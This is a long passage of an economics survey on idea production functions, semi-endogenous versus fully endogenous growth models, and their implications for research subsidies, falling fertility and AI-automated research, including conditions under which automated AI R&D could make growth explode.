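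The size of β also depends on the units of technology. Tripling the transistors on a chip doesn't triple its value to the economy, so the estimates for chips and TFP are not on the same scale. If TFP is A^σ, as in Jones's simple economy, the β for ideas is σ times the β for TFP. With σ at one third, a β of 3.1 for TFP becomes about 1 for ideas, and φ is roughly zero instead of −2.1. A φ of −2.1 therefore doesn't prove that old ideas get in the way of new ones, because the value depends on the choice of units. But a β of zero stays zero in any of these units, so changing them cannot reconcile Romer's value with falling research productivity.

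### Could the data be wrong?

Official statistics miss some research. Jones notes that the American definition probably left out the early work of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, because it emphasised research requiring the equivalent of a four-year degree. Research has also become more formal, so some of the measured increase may come from counting kinds of work that earlier statistics missed. But even if research as a share of employment grew at half the measured rate, the number of researchers in the five countries still rose about 3.7-fold. With φ and λ equal to one, that should have raised growth from 2% to more than 7%.

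Wasted effort is another possible explanation, and it would lower ν without changing φ. Scientists may spend more of their time on paperwork than they used to, or repeat one another's work. Companies may also do research mainly to protect their market position, which Bloom and colleagues mention as a possible cause of the decline. The distinction matters for policy because a government could cut paperwork, but it could not replace the easy discoveries that have already been made.

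Waste would have to be enormous to explain the whole decline. If researchers wasted no effort in the 1930s and waste half of it today, β for the American economy drops from 3.4 to about 2.8. If they waste 90% today, β is still about 1.3. If the early figures left out half of all research, β also drops to about 2.8. Keeping φ at one would require ν to have fallen 41-fold. This can't be ruled out from the totals, which show only that research productivity fell. Jones considered a steady unexplained decline of this kind and rejected it as ad hoc.

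Counting foreign research makes little difference to the result. Bloom and colleagues divide American TFP growth by American research alone, which is a weakness because Jones warns against applying the model to single countries. But research has expanded abroad too. The headcount for the five countries grew by 4.8% a year while American productivity grew by 1.46%, which gives a β of about 3.3 at λ = 1, almost the same as the estimate from American spending. Adding more countries doesn't restore the link between researchers and growth in recent years either. Jones reports that research employment grew by 3.0% a year worldwide and 2.1% in the United States from 2003 to 2018.

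### A challenge from patents

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, accept that growth has not kept up with research but dispute the explanation. They object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth by assuming that the two move one for one, so anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or weaker competition, looks like a shortage of ideas. An economist can also always fit the data by choosing a different β for each industry and period.

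Fort and colleagues instead count patents. They linked American patents to census records of all private businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021, and studied how research leads to patents separately from how patents lead to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. Among publicly traded companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues had studied, patents per dollar fell, but breakthrough patents per dollar rose. The increase in a firm's patents for each 1% of extra research spending also grew, from 0.26% to 0.48%.

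The second step held up as well. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. However, the growth not explained by a firm's own patents declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is that firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas.

This is good evidence against the claim that each researcher finds fewer ideas than before, if patents are a fair measure of ideas. But patents cover only some ideas, and their number also depends on what firms choose to protect and what the patent office approves. The study adjusts for quality and for changes common to all firms, which helps but cannot establish how much an average patent is worth.

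If A is the stock of patents, a rise in patents per researcher shows only that φ is above zero, while Romer's equation requires it to be one. In the same census data, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, so more research still did not bring faster growth, whatever the reason.

### Which values of φ remain

All the estimates of φ so far assume that λ is one. Bloom and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that duplication matters less when research expands gradually, and partly because economists don't agree on another value. A lower λ blames more of the disappointing growth on duplication and less on the difficulty of finding ideas. Applying it to the 2017 figures gives these values:

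| λ | φ for the whole US economy | φ for chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | −0.2 | 0.95 |

For the whole economy, φ stays well below one at any plausible λ. Jones needed this evidence because he had conceded that a φ of 0.95 is hard to tell apart from a φ of one. Even if the slowdown in TFP growth had nothing to do with research, φ would reach 0.95 only if λ were about 0.02, which means that doubling the number of researchers would yield about 1% more ideas. Otherwise, anyone defending a φ near one would have to argue that ν kept falling for reasons unrelated to the stock of knowledge.

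For computer chips, φ could be as high as 0.95 if duplication of research is severe. That is close enough to one for Romer's equation to work well for decades with a constant number of researchers. A single technology can therefore have far higher returns to knowledge than the economy as a whole.

The returns to research, r, are easier to estimate than φ because the estimate doesn't depend on λ when growth is steady. The five-country headcount gives an r of 0.30 for the whole economy. Jones's statistical estimates of it range from about 0.05 to one third, with the lower values more likely if the productivity slowdown is real and λ is small.

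## Jones's semi-endogenous model

If technology grows about a third as fast as research effort, as the estimates of r suggest, growth can be steady as long as the number of researchers keeps rising. In Jones's 1995 model, where φ is below one, this gives a simple formula for the long-run growth rate.

### Deriving the long-run growth rate

The growth rate of technology, g, is

g = ν · E^λ · A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

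Suppose research effort, E, grows at a constant rate n. The extra researchers push g up by λn a year, while the growing stock of ideas pulls it down by βg a year. Both effects are percentage changes in g itself, so a fall in growth from 2% to 1.9% counts as −5%. Together they give

growth rate of g = λn − βg

Growth is steady when the right side is zero, which happens at

g = λn/β = λn/(1 − φ)

The growth rate of technology is r times the growth rate of research effort. If β is 3.1, the published estimate for the American economy, and λ is 1, then research effort growing by 4% a year makes technology grow by 4/3.1, or about 1.3% a year. If research effort grows by 1% a year, technology grows by about 0.3%.

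An economy that starts away from this rate moves towards it. Suppose research effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 3%. Ideas then get harder to find so quickly that g falls by 3.1 × 3% − 4%, or about 5%, in a year, from 3% to roughly 2.8%. If technology is growing by only 0.5%, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder problems, and g rises. Economists call a path on which every quantity grows at a constant rate a balanced growth path, and this one is stable for any φ below one. In Romer's model β is zero, so nothing offsets λn, and g keeps rising as long as research effort grows.

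Proofs of stability in richer versions of the model usually cover only economies that start close to the path. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, prove it for any starting point in a version with machines, provided that returns diminish strongly enough and that more knowledge does not, on balance, reduce the flow of new ideas. They also find an exception in their model, which runs in discrete periods and has some knowledge become obsolete in each. If φ is negative enough, a large stock of knowledge makes new ideas so scarce that obsolescence outpaces discovery. The stock then shrinks, ideas become easier to find, and the economy can swing between high and low innovation. This exception has little practical relevance to the economies discussed here. With one-year periods and 5% of knowledge becoming obsolete annually, φ would have to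 be below about −30 in the simplest version, and even the estimate for corn seed is only −6.2.

### From researchers to population

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population if a rising share of people do research, but that share cannot exceed 100%. Once it stops rising, research effort grows only as fast as the population, and n becomes the population growth rate. Better training also cannot substitute indefinitely for a growing number of researchers. Jones points out that if each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive and every researcher studies for 20 years, their productivity is higher by a fixed factor but does not keep growing.

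This is why economists call the model semi-endogenous. Groth (2016), in *Robustness issues and scale effects*, calls growth semi-endogenous when a mechanism inside the model generates it but it lasts only if something outside the model also grows, in this case the population. He warns that "fully endogenous" sounds like a deeper explanation than "semi-endogenous", although the two kinds of model differ only in the value of a parameter.

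Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus both derived the link between population and growth in the 1960s, before Jones built his model, according to Jones's history of the subject in *Growth and Ideas*. Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result". Phelps soon came to believe it, and wrote in 1968 that he would not rerun history with half as many people if he could, for fear of losing Mozart.

In Romer's model, a larger research population makes the economy grow faster forever, which economists call a strong scale effect. In Jones's model, it only makes the economy richer, a weak scale effect. With r at 0.32, an economy with twice as many people as another ends up with technology about 25% better, but the two grow at the same rate.

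The n in the formula applies to all the countries that produce new knowledge, taken together, so the model does not imply that a country can speed up its growth by having more children.

### What a research subsidy can and cannot do

Suppose a government subsidy doubles the number of researchers overnight, and research effort then keeps growing at its old rate. If λ = 1, the growth rate of technology doubles immediately. Ideas then get harder to find faster than before, so the growth rate gradually returns to its original level. The table shows this path for β = 3.1.

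| | Research effort grows 4% a year | Research effort grows 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Technology growth before the subsidy | 1.29% | 0.32% |
| Just after | 2.58% | 0.65% |
| After 10 years | 1.94% | 0.59% |
| After 50 years | 1.38% | 0.46% |
| After 100 years | 1.30% | 0.40% |
| Final level of technology, compared with no subsidy | 25% higher | 25% higher |

The subsidy doesn't change the long-run growth rate, λn/β, because it affects none of those three numbers. It does make the economy permanently richer. In Le Van and colleagues' model, a higher saving rate has the same effect.

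The extra growth can last a long time. Jones calculates that an economy growing at 2% needs 14 years to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1% if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2, the estimate for computer chips. The return is so slow at the lower β because 1% growth then requires research effort to grow by only 0.2% a year, and the speed at which the gap closes depends on λn. As the table shows, a subsidy also wears off more slowly when research effort is growing slowly.

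Moving more people into research could raise income by a large but finite amount. Jones estimates that one or two people in a thousand worldwide do research. In his simplest model, with r at one third and everyone equally good at research, long-run income per person is highest when a quarter of the population does research. It is then about four times what it would be with today's share. The real gain would be smaller because people differ in talent.

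In some versions of the model, policy can change long-run growth, and research subsidies can even reduce it. If people choose how many children to have, a subsidy can draw them into research and away from raising families, which slows population growth and therefore the growth of technology. In *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Subsidies*, Segerstrom (1998) lets firms choose between improving existing products and inventing new ones, and finds that a permanent increase in the subsidy reduces long-run growth for a wide range of parameter values.

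### Where American growth since 1950 came from

Although long-run growth depends on population in Jones's model, population does not explain most past growth. Jones breaks down by source the roughly 2% annual growth in American income per person since 1950.

| Source | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | people cannot spend their whole lives in school |
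| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | the share cannot exceed 100% |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 | nothing remains to gain once their use is ideal |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 | the share cannot exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | none, while the population keeps growing |

Machines don't appear in the table because capital has grown at about the same rate as output. Population growth accounts for a sixth of the total, which Jones rounds to about 20%. All the other sources are one-off improvements spread over decades. For example, schooling rose from about seven years for Americans born in the 1880s to almost fourteen for those born in the 1970s, and women's entry into paid work raised the employed share of the population from around 55% to 62%.

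Growth that depends so heavily on temporary sources can still look steady. In Solow's model, a single increase in the share of output invested speeds up growth temporarily. If the share rises a little every year, each increase makes up for the fading effect of earlier ones, and growth can stay above its long-run rate until the share can rise no further. Jones thinks increases in schooling and research have kept US growth above its long-run rate in the same way. A century of stable growth is therefore weak evidence that the economy is near its balanced growth path.

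Jones calls the accounting a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some entries are close to guesses. The 0.3 for better use of talent comes from work by Chang-Tai Hsieh, Jones and others on declining discrimination against women and Black Americans. Other researchers have found that resource allocation in American manufacturing has worsened, although much of the apparent decline may be measurement error.

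The split between research and population is also uncertain because it depends on r. Jones attributes one percentage point of growth to new ideas and assumes that r is one third, so research effort must have grown by 3% a year. He takes labour force growth to be 1% and assigns the other 2% to the rising share of researchers. Costas Arkolakis and colleagues used European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 to estimate the effect of population on productivity, and their estimates run from 0.7 to 1.3. If r were 0.7, population growth would account for 0.7 percentage points of American growth, over a third of the total, but research effort would have grown by only 1.4% a year, much more slowly than any of the researcher counts. Jones suspects that such regional estimates are too high because they include activity that moved from one place to another. If research effort instead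 grew by 4.8% a year, as the five-country headcount did, r would be about 0.2 and population growth would contribute only 0.2 points.

### Slower growth ahead

Once the temporary sources of growth run out, only population growth continues to raise income per person. If r is one third and the population grows by 1% a year, income per person would grow by about 0.3% a year and take over 200 years to double, compared with 35 years if it grew by 2% a year.

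Some sources of growth are already weakening. The share of young Americans who finish high school or college has levelled off since the 1990s. Research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. If the lower rate were permanent, long-run growth would be about a third lower under the formula.

The model gives little indication of when growth would slow, and Jones allows that the old trends could continue for another 50 or 100 years. There are plenty of potential researchers. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. If the world eventually had three times as many researchers, income would be 44% higher at r = 1/3, and with seven times as many, 91% higher. If half of either gain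 arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. These are one-off gains, but they could delay the slowdown for generations.

### Has the knife edge only moved?

Jones's model needs no exact value of φ, but its steady growth depends on his linear equation for population, dL/dt = n · L. By Solow's test, this equation is no more robust than Romer's. If the exponent on L were 1.05 instead of one, a population that began by growing 1% a year would become infinite after 2,000 years. If the exponent were 0.95, population growth would slowly fall toward zero, and so would technology growth.

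Jones defends using a linear equation for population by arguing that people reproduce in proportion to their number. He compares this to cell division. Some bacteria double every 20 minutes, and with unlimited food a colony could match the mass of the Earth in two days. He calls population only the "least objectionable" place for a linear equation.

Solow was not persuaded. In a 2003 comment that Growiec quotes, he argued that birth rates probably depend on population size, and that environmental and social pressures tend to produce S-shaped curves instead of exponential ones. Growiec adds that such curves describe isolated animal populations best and asks whether people are so different.

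Jones and Solow are partly addressing different questions. Jones holds people's decisions fixed, and if the birth rate per person doesn't change, twice as many people will clearly have twice as many children. Solow argues that the birth rate does not stay fixed. Even if the equation is exactly linear, the population keeps growing only while births exceed deaths, and biology doesn't guarantee that they will. Jones acknowledges that this is a separate question.

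Jones has a better defence, which is to treat population growth as a fact and ask what it implies for income. The model then doesn't need the population to grow exponentially. An economist can put in the actual number of researchers over time, and the equation gives a path for technology at any φ below one. This defence explains why growth was fairly steady while research effort was growing fairly steadily, but it doesn't explain why growth should be steady forever.

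This matters because birth rates are falling. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. Jones reports that between 2015 and 2020 the rate was 1.7 in China and in high-income countries as a group, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. If the number of researchers stopped growing, and β were 3.1, the growth rate of technology would fall from 1.3% a year to about 0.26% after a century. Technology would keep improving without limit, but ever more slowly.

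If the number of researchers shrinks, progress eventually stops. If it falls by 1% a year and technology initially grows at the same 1.3%, technology approaches a ceiling about 70% above its starting level. Jones calls this the empty planet, a world in which living standards stagnate while the population disappears. Romer's equation, with φ at one, also produces a ceiling, though a higher one, at 3.7 times the starting level. Falling fertility therefore doesn't favour Romer's model over Jones's, but it does mean that the linear population equation cannot guarantee the permanent growth for which Jones introduced it.

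### Why the model is stable

In Jones's model, better technology makes further percentage improvements harder to find. It also makes society richer, and a richer society can afford to put a larger share of its people into research, but only up to a limit. Better technology does not affect population growth, which the model takes as given.

The model of Le Van and colleagues shows this condition by adding a link from output to research. Part of each year's output pays for laboratories, software and other research inputs, so better technology raises output and thereby funds more research. The balanced growth path becomes unstable if this feedback is strong enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Jones's model lacks this feedback because higher output does not produce more researchers.

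## Replies from defenders of fully endogenous growth

In Jones's model, research subsidies cannot change the long-run growth rate, and growth fades if the population stops growing. Many economists were reluctant to accept either conclusion. They agreed that Jones had refuted the first endogenous growth models, because growth had not risen with the number of researchers. But they thought φ could still equal one if something else kept additional researchers from speeding up growth.

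### More people, more products

Alwyn Young suggested in 1998 that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more and more products. Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Peter Howitt published models with the same idea in 1998 and 1999.

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products. Because φ is one within each product, ten researchers can improve a product by 2% a year forever. If the population doubles, there are 2,000 researchers and 200 products, so each product still has ten researchers and improves by 2% a year. If a subsidy instead doubles the share of people who do research, each product gets 20 researchers and growth rises permanently. Policy can therefore change long-run growth even though the size of the population has no effect on it.

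Jones replied with a short derivation. Let L be the population, s the share of people in research and L^b the number of products. Each product then has s · L^(1−b) researchers, and income per person grows at

g = v · b · n + ν · s · L^(1−b)

The first term is the gain from variety, where n is population growth and v is the percentage gain in income from 1% more products. The second is the gain from improving existing products. Population drops out of the second term only if b is exactly one. The table shows the second term for a population that grows by 1% a year with a constant share of researchers.

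| b | Growth from better products at the start | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Romer) | 2.0% | 5.4% | rises without limit |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.3% | rises without limit |
| 0.9 | 2.0% | 2.2% | rises without limit |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1.1 | 2.0% | 1.8% | fades to zero |
| 1.5 | 2.0% | 1.2% | fades to zero |

The model thus needs b = 1 in addition to φ = 1. Jones also points out that the first term is a weak scale effect, since a larger population has more products and is therefore richer. Many of these papers have "growth without scale effects" in their titles, but they remove only the strong kind. Evidence that larger economies are richer therefore doesn't favor either school. Francisco Alcalá and Antonio Ciccone, for example, estimate that a 10% larger workforce goes with 2% higher output per worker.

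The second condition is easier to defend than the first. Any b between about 0.9 and 1.1 keeps growth close to 2% for a century, and there is an economic reason for b to be near one. Suppose that starting a firm costs the wages of 50 workers. If the population doubles, total profits measured in wages also double, so new firms enter until there are twice as many and profits per firm are back where they were. Much as in Solow's 1956 model, a market process moves the economy towards the required value.

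This mechanism works only if the cost of entry, measured in labour, stays constant. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* that if entry costs grew faster than firms' profits, the number of firms would lag behind the population and growth would explode. They cite evidence by Christopher Laincz and Peretto that the number of American firms has kept pace with the population. However, the mechanism does not explain why φ should be one within each product.

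### When the two kinds of research help each other

In the models of Young and his successors, the number of existing products neither helps nor hinders researchers who work on quality, beyond spreading them more thinly. Li (2002), in *Growth and scale effects*, thought this unrealistic, because knowledge is known to spread between industries. Let V be the number of products and Q their quality. His equations are

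dV/dt = (researchers on new products) · V^a · Q^c / Q

dQ/dt = (researchers on quality) · V^a′ · Q^c′ / V

Dividing by Q in the first equation reflects that a new product must match the quality of existing ones, which gets harder as quality rises. Dividing by V in the second spreads the quality researchers over all products. The four exponents measure how much each kind of knowledge helps each kind of research. For V and Q to grow at constant rates while the number of researchers grows at n, two conditions must hold:

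n = (1 − a) · g_V + (1 − c) · g_Q

n = (1 − a′) · g_V + (1 − c′) · g_Q

Two different equations in two unknowns have one solution, which depends only on population growth and the exponents. If a = 0, c = 0.9, a′ = 0.2 and c′ = 0.8, and the population grows by 1% a year, the number of products grows by 0.83% a year and quality by 1.67%. Growth is semi-endogenous again, because moving researchers from one task to the other, or hiring more of them, changes neither rate in the long run.

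Policy can affect long-run growth only if the two equations are the same, which requires a = a′ and c = c′. The product-proliferation models meet both conditions by setting a and a′ to zero and c and c′ to one. Under both equations, the number of products then grows as fast as the population, and research incentives can determine quality growth. Li also shows that if products can improve in several separate ways, as computers do with faster chips, larger memories and better screens, more exact conditions must hold for policy to affect long-run growth, with at least k needed for k kinds of research.

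Li did not think this settled the question. Firms invest in their ability to learn from others, so the exponents may respond to incentives, and some economic force might push them towards the required values. Nobody had identified such a force, and Li left open whether one exists.

### A floor under the growth of knowledge

Dalgaard and Kreiner dispute that endogenous growth needs an exact exponent. Economists write the idea production function with constant exponents because the algebra is convenient. In a more general function, returns to knowledge could decrease at first, increase, or alternate between the two. Growth continues with a constant population as long as the marginal product of knowledge, meaning the number of extra ideas per year that one more existing idea yields, settles at some positive number as knowledge accumulates. They ask why a new piece of information should ever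 become completely useless for finding others.

Their example replaces the usual equation with one in which knowledge and researchers can substitute for each other to different degrees. In general it is

dA/dt = [(κA)^((ε−1)/ε) + (mE)^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution, and κ and m are constants. Two values of ε show how it works. At ε = 2, the equation becomes

dA/dt = (√(κA) + √(mE))²

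Dividing by A gives a growth rate of (√κ + √(mE/A))². As knowledge accumulates, the second term vanishes and growth settles at κ. At ε = 0.5, the equation is instead

dA/dt = 1 / (1/(κA) + 1/(mE))

Researchers can now find at most mE ideas a year, however much they already know, so with a constant number of researchers the growth rate falls to zero. At ε = 1, the function is the familiar one with constant exponents. The table compares the three cases, each with a constant number of researchers and 2% initial growth.

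| Elasticity of substitution | κ | Growth after 100 years | After 500 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1 (with φ = 0.5) | – | 1.0% | 0.3% | zero |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.9% | 0.2% | zero |

Returns to knowledge diminish in all three rows, yet growth continues forever in the first. Dalgaard and Kreiner conclude that nobody can say which theory is more realistic, because nobody knows whether the elasticity is above or below one. They doubt that economists could ever estimate it, even with good data on every input.

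This shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out permanent growth, but it doesn't remove the knife edge. When knowledge is abundant, the equation with ε = 2 is approximately dA/dt = κA, which is linear, like Romer's. It is linear because doubling both knowledge and researchers exactly doubles the flow of ideas. If the whole right-hand side were raised to the power 0.95, growth would fade to zero, and with 1.05 it would explode. Groth (2010), in *A review of innovation-based growth models*, makes the same objection in general terms, arguing that returns that only approach constancy in the long run are still a knife-edge case.

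The question about useless information also doesn't address the alternative. At φ = 0.5, each new idea always helps researchers find more, but by less and less. Permanent exponential growth requires that contribution to stay above a fixed minimum, which is a much stronger condition than never being useless.

The equation for ε = 2 also has the odd implication that knowledge would grow at rate κ even with no researchers. For the same reason, a research subsidy cannot change the long-run rate, as Dalgaard and Kreiner acknowledge. Their example therefore makes growth independent of population, but it does not give policy the lasting influence that most defenders of endogenous growth hoped to restore.

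### Peretto's model and the cost of variety

Peretto returned to the problem in 2018 with a model of robust endogenous growth, and again in 2025 with Massari. In these models, the entry of firms absorbs increasing returns that would otherwise make growth explode. Trammell (2025), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, thinks these models avoid the linearity critique. Exactly exponential growth still requires some exact condition, by Growiec's theorem, but it need not be an implausible one like φ = 1.

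Davidson noticed that if a government fixed the number of products in the 2018 model and kept total research constant, growth would become hyperbolic for most parameter values, and output would reach infinity at a finite date. So the model is stable only because new firms keep drawing researchers away from existing products, and it implies that a ban on new products would make everyone extremely rich.

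Trammell found that the difficulty extends to almost every product-proliferation model. In those models, reducing the number of products quickly enough makes output infinite in an arbitrarily short time. In a slower example, suppose that v = 1/3, so that halving the number of products lowers income by about 21%, and that products improve by 2% a year. Halving the number of products gives each remaining one twice as many researchers, so it improves by 4% a year. The faster improvement makes up for the lost variety in about 12 years, after which income is higher than it would have been without the cut.

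If the number of products halves each time quality doubles, the first doubling takes 35 years, the second 17 and the third 9. Quality would therefore approach infinity after about 70 years, even with a constant number of researchers. In practice, the halving has to stop when one product is left. Starting from a million products, this takes 20 rounds, by which time income is about 10,000 times higher.

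Real researchers couldn't switch products instantly, and few people would want to live with a single product. But *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) finds large gains from far less drastic changes. Under standard assumptions, permanently reducing product variety to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in consumption. Trammell objects that any country, and perhaps a single firm or charity, could have tried this at any time. It seems implausible to me that they would all have passed up gains this large.

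One reply is to assume that extra researchers add very little to progress on any one product. In Young's original model, this progress rises roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers, so concentrating them on fewer products gains almost nothing. But under this assumption, growth would not have sped up much even if the number of products had never changed, so product proliferation would no longer be the main explanation of the evidence against Romer. Aghion and colleagues use a milder version and cap how fast any product can improve.

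### What the American data favour

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, used American data from 1950 to 2000 to test the product-proliferation models against Jones's. Productivity growth averaged 1.4% a year and had no trend. The number of researchers in the five largest research economies kept rising, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds. In Jones's model, such a fall should eventually slow productivity growth. In the product-proliferation models, growth can stay steady as long as the share of resources going to research is constant, and American research spending remained between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000.

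Ha and Howitt then looked for stable long-run relationships. Two rising series are cointegrated if some fixed combination of them keeps returning to the same level. Jones's model implies that the logarithms of productivity and research effort are cointegrated, but they did not find this in the data. The rival models imply that research effort per product keeps returning to its average, and all seven of their measures of it passed a test for this.

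Finally, they fitted both models to data that ended in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000. The average error of Jones's model was almost twice that of the other model, because it kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising. Over the whole half-century, though, neither model fitted much better than a straight line.

These results depend heavily on how one measures research. The trend in research spending as a share of GDP rose by only about a fifth, but the number of American researchers per worker roughly doubled. If researchers per worker is the right measure of research per product and λ is one, productivity growth should have doubled too. Research spending excluding military and space projects rose steadily as a share of GDP, and Ha and Howitt concede that on this measure the trends fit Jones's model better. They prefer to include military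 research because it contributed so much to the computer and aircraft industries, and their forecasting result holds on both measures.

The end date also matters because the test stopped in 2000, after productivity growth had been rising for 25 years, and American productivity growth has since slowed. Ha and Howitt say that none of their tests is decisive, partly because 50 years is a short period for detecting long-run relationships.

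Later work has not settled the matter. Ji and Seater (2019) describe the empirical support for the product-proliferation models as strong and cite several further studies by Jakob Madsen and others. Groth lists three papers that support Jones's 1995 tests and three that partly challenge them. In one of the latter, Narayana Kocherlakota and Kei-Mu Yi find that taxes reduce growth once public spending is accounted for. Dalgaard and Kreiner use this finding to argue that growth may look unresponsive to policy because taxes lower it while the spending they fund raises it.

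Ha and Howitt also answer Jones's complaint that their theory requires two exact conditions. They argue that fixing φ and b at one leaves fewer parameters to adjust, which makes the theory easier to refute, so the data's failure to refute it counts in its favour. This is a fair point about forecasting over a few decades, but it doesn't explain why either parameter should equal one.

### Products that run out of improvements

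The product-proliferation models imply that ten researchers can keep improving the same product by 2% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls for single products, which contradicts this.

Aghion and colleagues accept that finding and still defend endogenous growth. In their model, existing firms develop a product until they run out of improvements, while new firms invent replacements with plenty of room for improvement. Film cameras, for example, progressed from simple boxes to single-lens reflex cameras. When little remained to improve, digital cameras made new improvements possible in sensors and software. Ideas get harder to find within each product, but the economy keeps moving to new products.

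The model's parameters are chosen to match American growth of 2% a year and data on the size and closure of business establishments. In the model, if population growth fell from 1% a year to zero, growth in consumption per person would fall only from 2% to 1.78%. A 10% subsidy for developing existing products raises long-run growth by about half a percentage point. A 10% subsidy for inventing new products lowers it by 0.43 points, because the additional entrants reduce the profits that pay for development.

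The linear equation remains in the assumption that a new product's initial quality must be proportional to the average quality of existing products. If initial quality were fixed, average quality would stop rising and growth would be semi-endogenous. Proportionality again requires an exponent of one. With an exponent of 0.95, the initial quality of new products would gradually fall behind the average. Aghion and colleagues point to evidence that newer American factories start out more productive than older ones did. That evidence rules out a fixed starting point, but it can't show that the exponent is one.

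The model weakens the inference from single products to the whole economy, since φ could be well below one for every product and still be close to one overall. It fits the aggregate data less well, because if turnover sustains growth at a given share of people in research, the large rise in that share since 1950 should have made growth faster.

### What these models imply about AI

Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten and effort then stays at the new level relative to the population. The table starts from 2% growth and sets λ = 1 where it applies. The last two rows use the constants from Dalgaard and Kreiner's example above, with a constant population.

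| Model | Growth just afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Romer | 20% | stays at 20% |
| Jones, β = 3.1 | 20% | returns to its old path, with technology 2.1 times higher |
| Product proliferation, same number of products | 20% | stays at 20% |
| Product proliferation, ten times as many products | 2%, after a one-off gain | stays at 2%, with income 2.2 times higher |
| Dalgaard and Kreiner, ε = 2 | 5.3% | falls to 1% |
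| Dalgaard and Kreiner, ε = 0.5 | 3.6% | falls towards zero |

The product-proliferation models therefore allow either a permanent jump in growth or almost no change, depending on whether AI leads to more products or to more work on each. In the formula of Aghion and colleagues, long-run growth depends on the cost of inventing a product relative to the cost of improving one. Growth stays at 2% if AI halves both costs, but rises to about 6.4% if AI halves only the cost of improvement, provided products don't reach the cap on how fast they can improve.

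In the last row of the table, growth cannot exceed 4%, no matter how many AI researchers there are, because knowledge and researchers are poor substitutes. A similar limit arises when AI can do only some of the tasks in research.

None of these cases produces explosive growth, because research effort rises only once. Trammell considers full automation, in which machines do all the work and can also build more machines. In his view, if the product-proliferation models are right, either research on any one product has severely diminishing returns or the economy has been extraordinarily wasteful all along.

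In the first case, there may be a maximum speed at which anyone can improve a production process. For example, no team, however large or brilliant, could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. Output would still accelerate, because robots would build more robots, and better technology would make them multiply faster. If the number of robots grew by 30% a year at first and technology improved by at most 2% a year, the robots' growth rate would take at least 35 years to reach 60%. That rate would keep rising without limit, but output would be finite at every date, so there would be no singularity.

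In the second case, automated researchers could produce hyperbolic growth just by coordinating to concentrate on a few products, instead of reinventing similar ones to get patents. They wouldn't need to copy themselves, or be smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible, for the same reason he doubts the models that imply it.

His best guess is that rising difficulty, as in Jones's model, explains most but not all of the long decline in progress per researcher. He worries that forecasters of AI's effect on growth have relied almost exclusively on Jones's approach, partly because Jones has long been interested in AI.

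## Explosion with returns to knowledge below one, when researchers can be built

In Jones's model, better technology makes people richer but does not produce more researchers. AI could change that, because companies can build computers and copy software much faster than a society can raise and train scientists. If technology or output determines how much research gets done, Jones's equation can produce an explosion even when φ is well below one.

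### When better software supplies the researchers

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of computers. Let A be the efficiency of that software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given computer. If an improvement halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to the technology itself:

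E = kA

The constant k depends on the number of computers and could be large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI systems match human experts at roughly today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers or more, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

Putting kA into the idea production function in place of E gives

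dA/dt = ν · k^λ · A^(λ+φ)

Apart from the constant, this is the equation dx/dt = x^p with p = λ + φ, so technology reaches infinity at a finite date whenever λ + φ > 1. Since β = 1 − φ, this condition means λ > β, or r > 1. Ord writes the exponent as 1 + λ − β and notes that Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec made the same substitution decades ago, in models where AI speeds up progress in computer chips.

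With a constant number of researchers, steady growth requires φ = 1. When software supplies the researchers and λ = 1, growth is steady at φ = 0 and explodes at any φ above zero. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, the threshold rises to φ = 0.5. The table shows how the growth rate changes each time technology doubles, with λ = 1.

| φ | r | Growth rate after A doubles, same researchers | Growth rate after A doubles, twice the researchers | Long run with AI researchers |
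|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 87% of its former level | 174% | explosion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 71% | 141% | explosion |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% | steady growth |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 35% | 71% | growth fades |
| −2.1 | 0.32 | 12% | 23% | growth fades |

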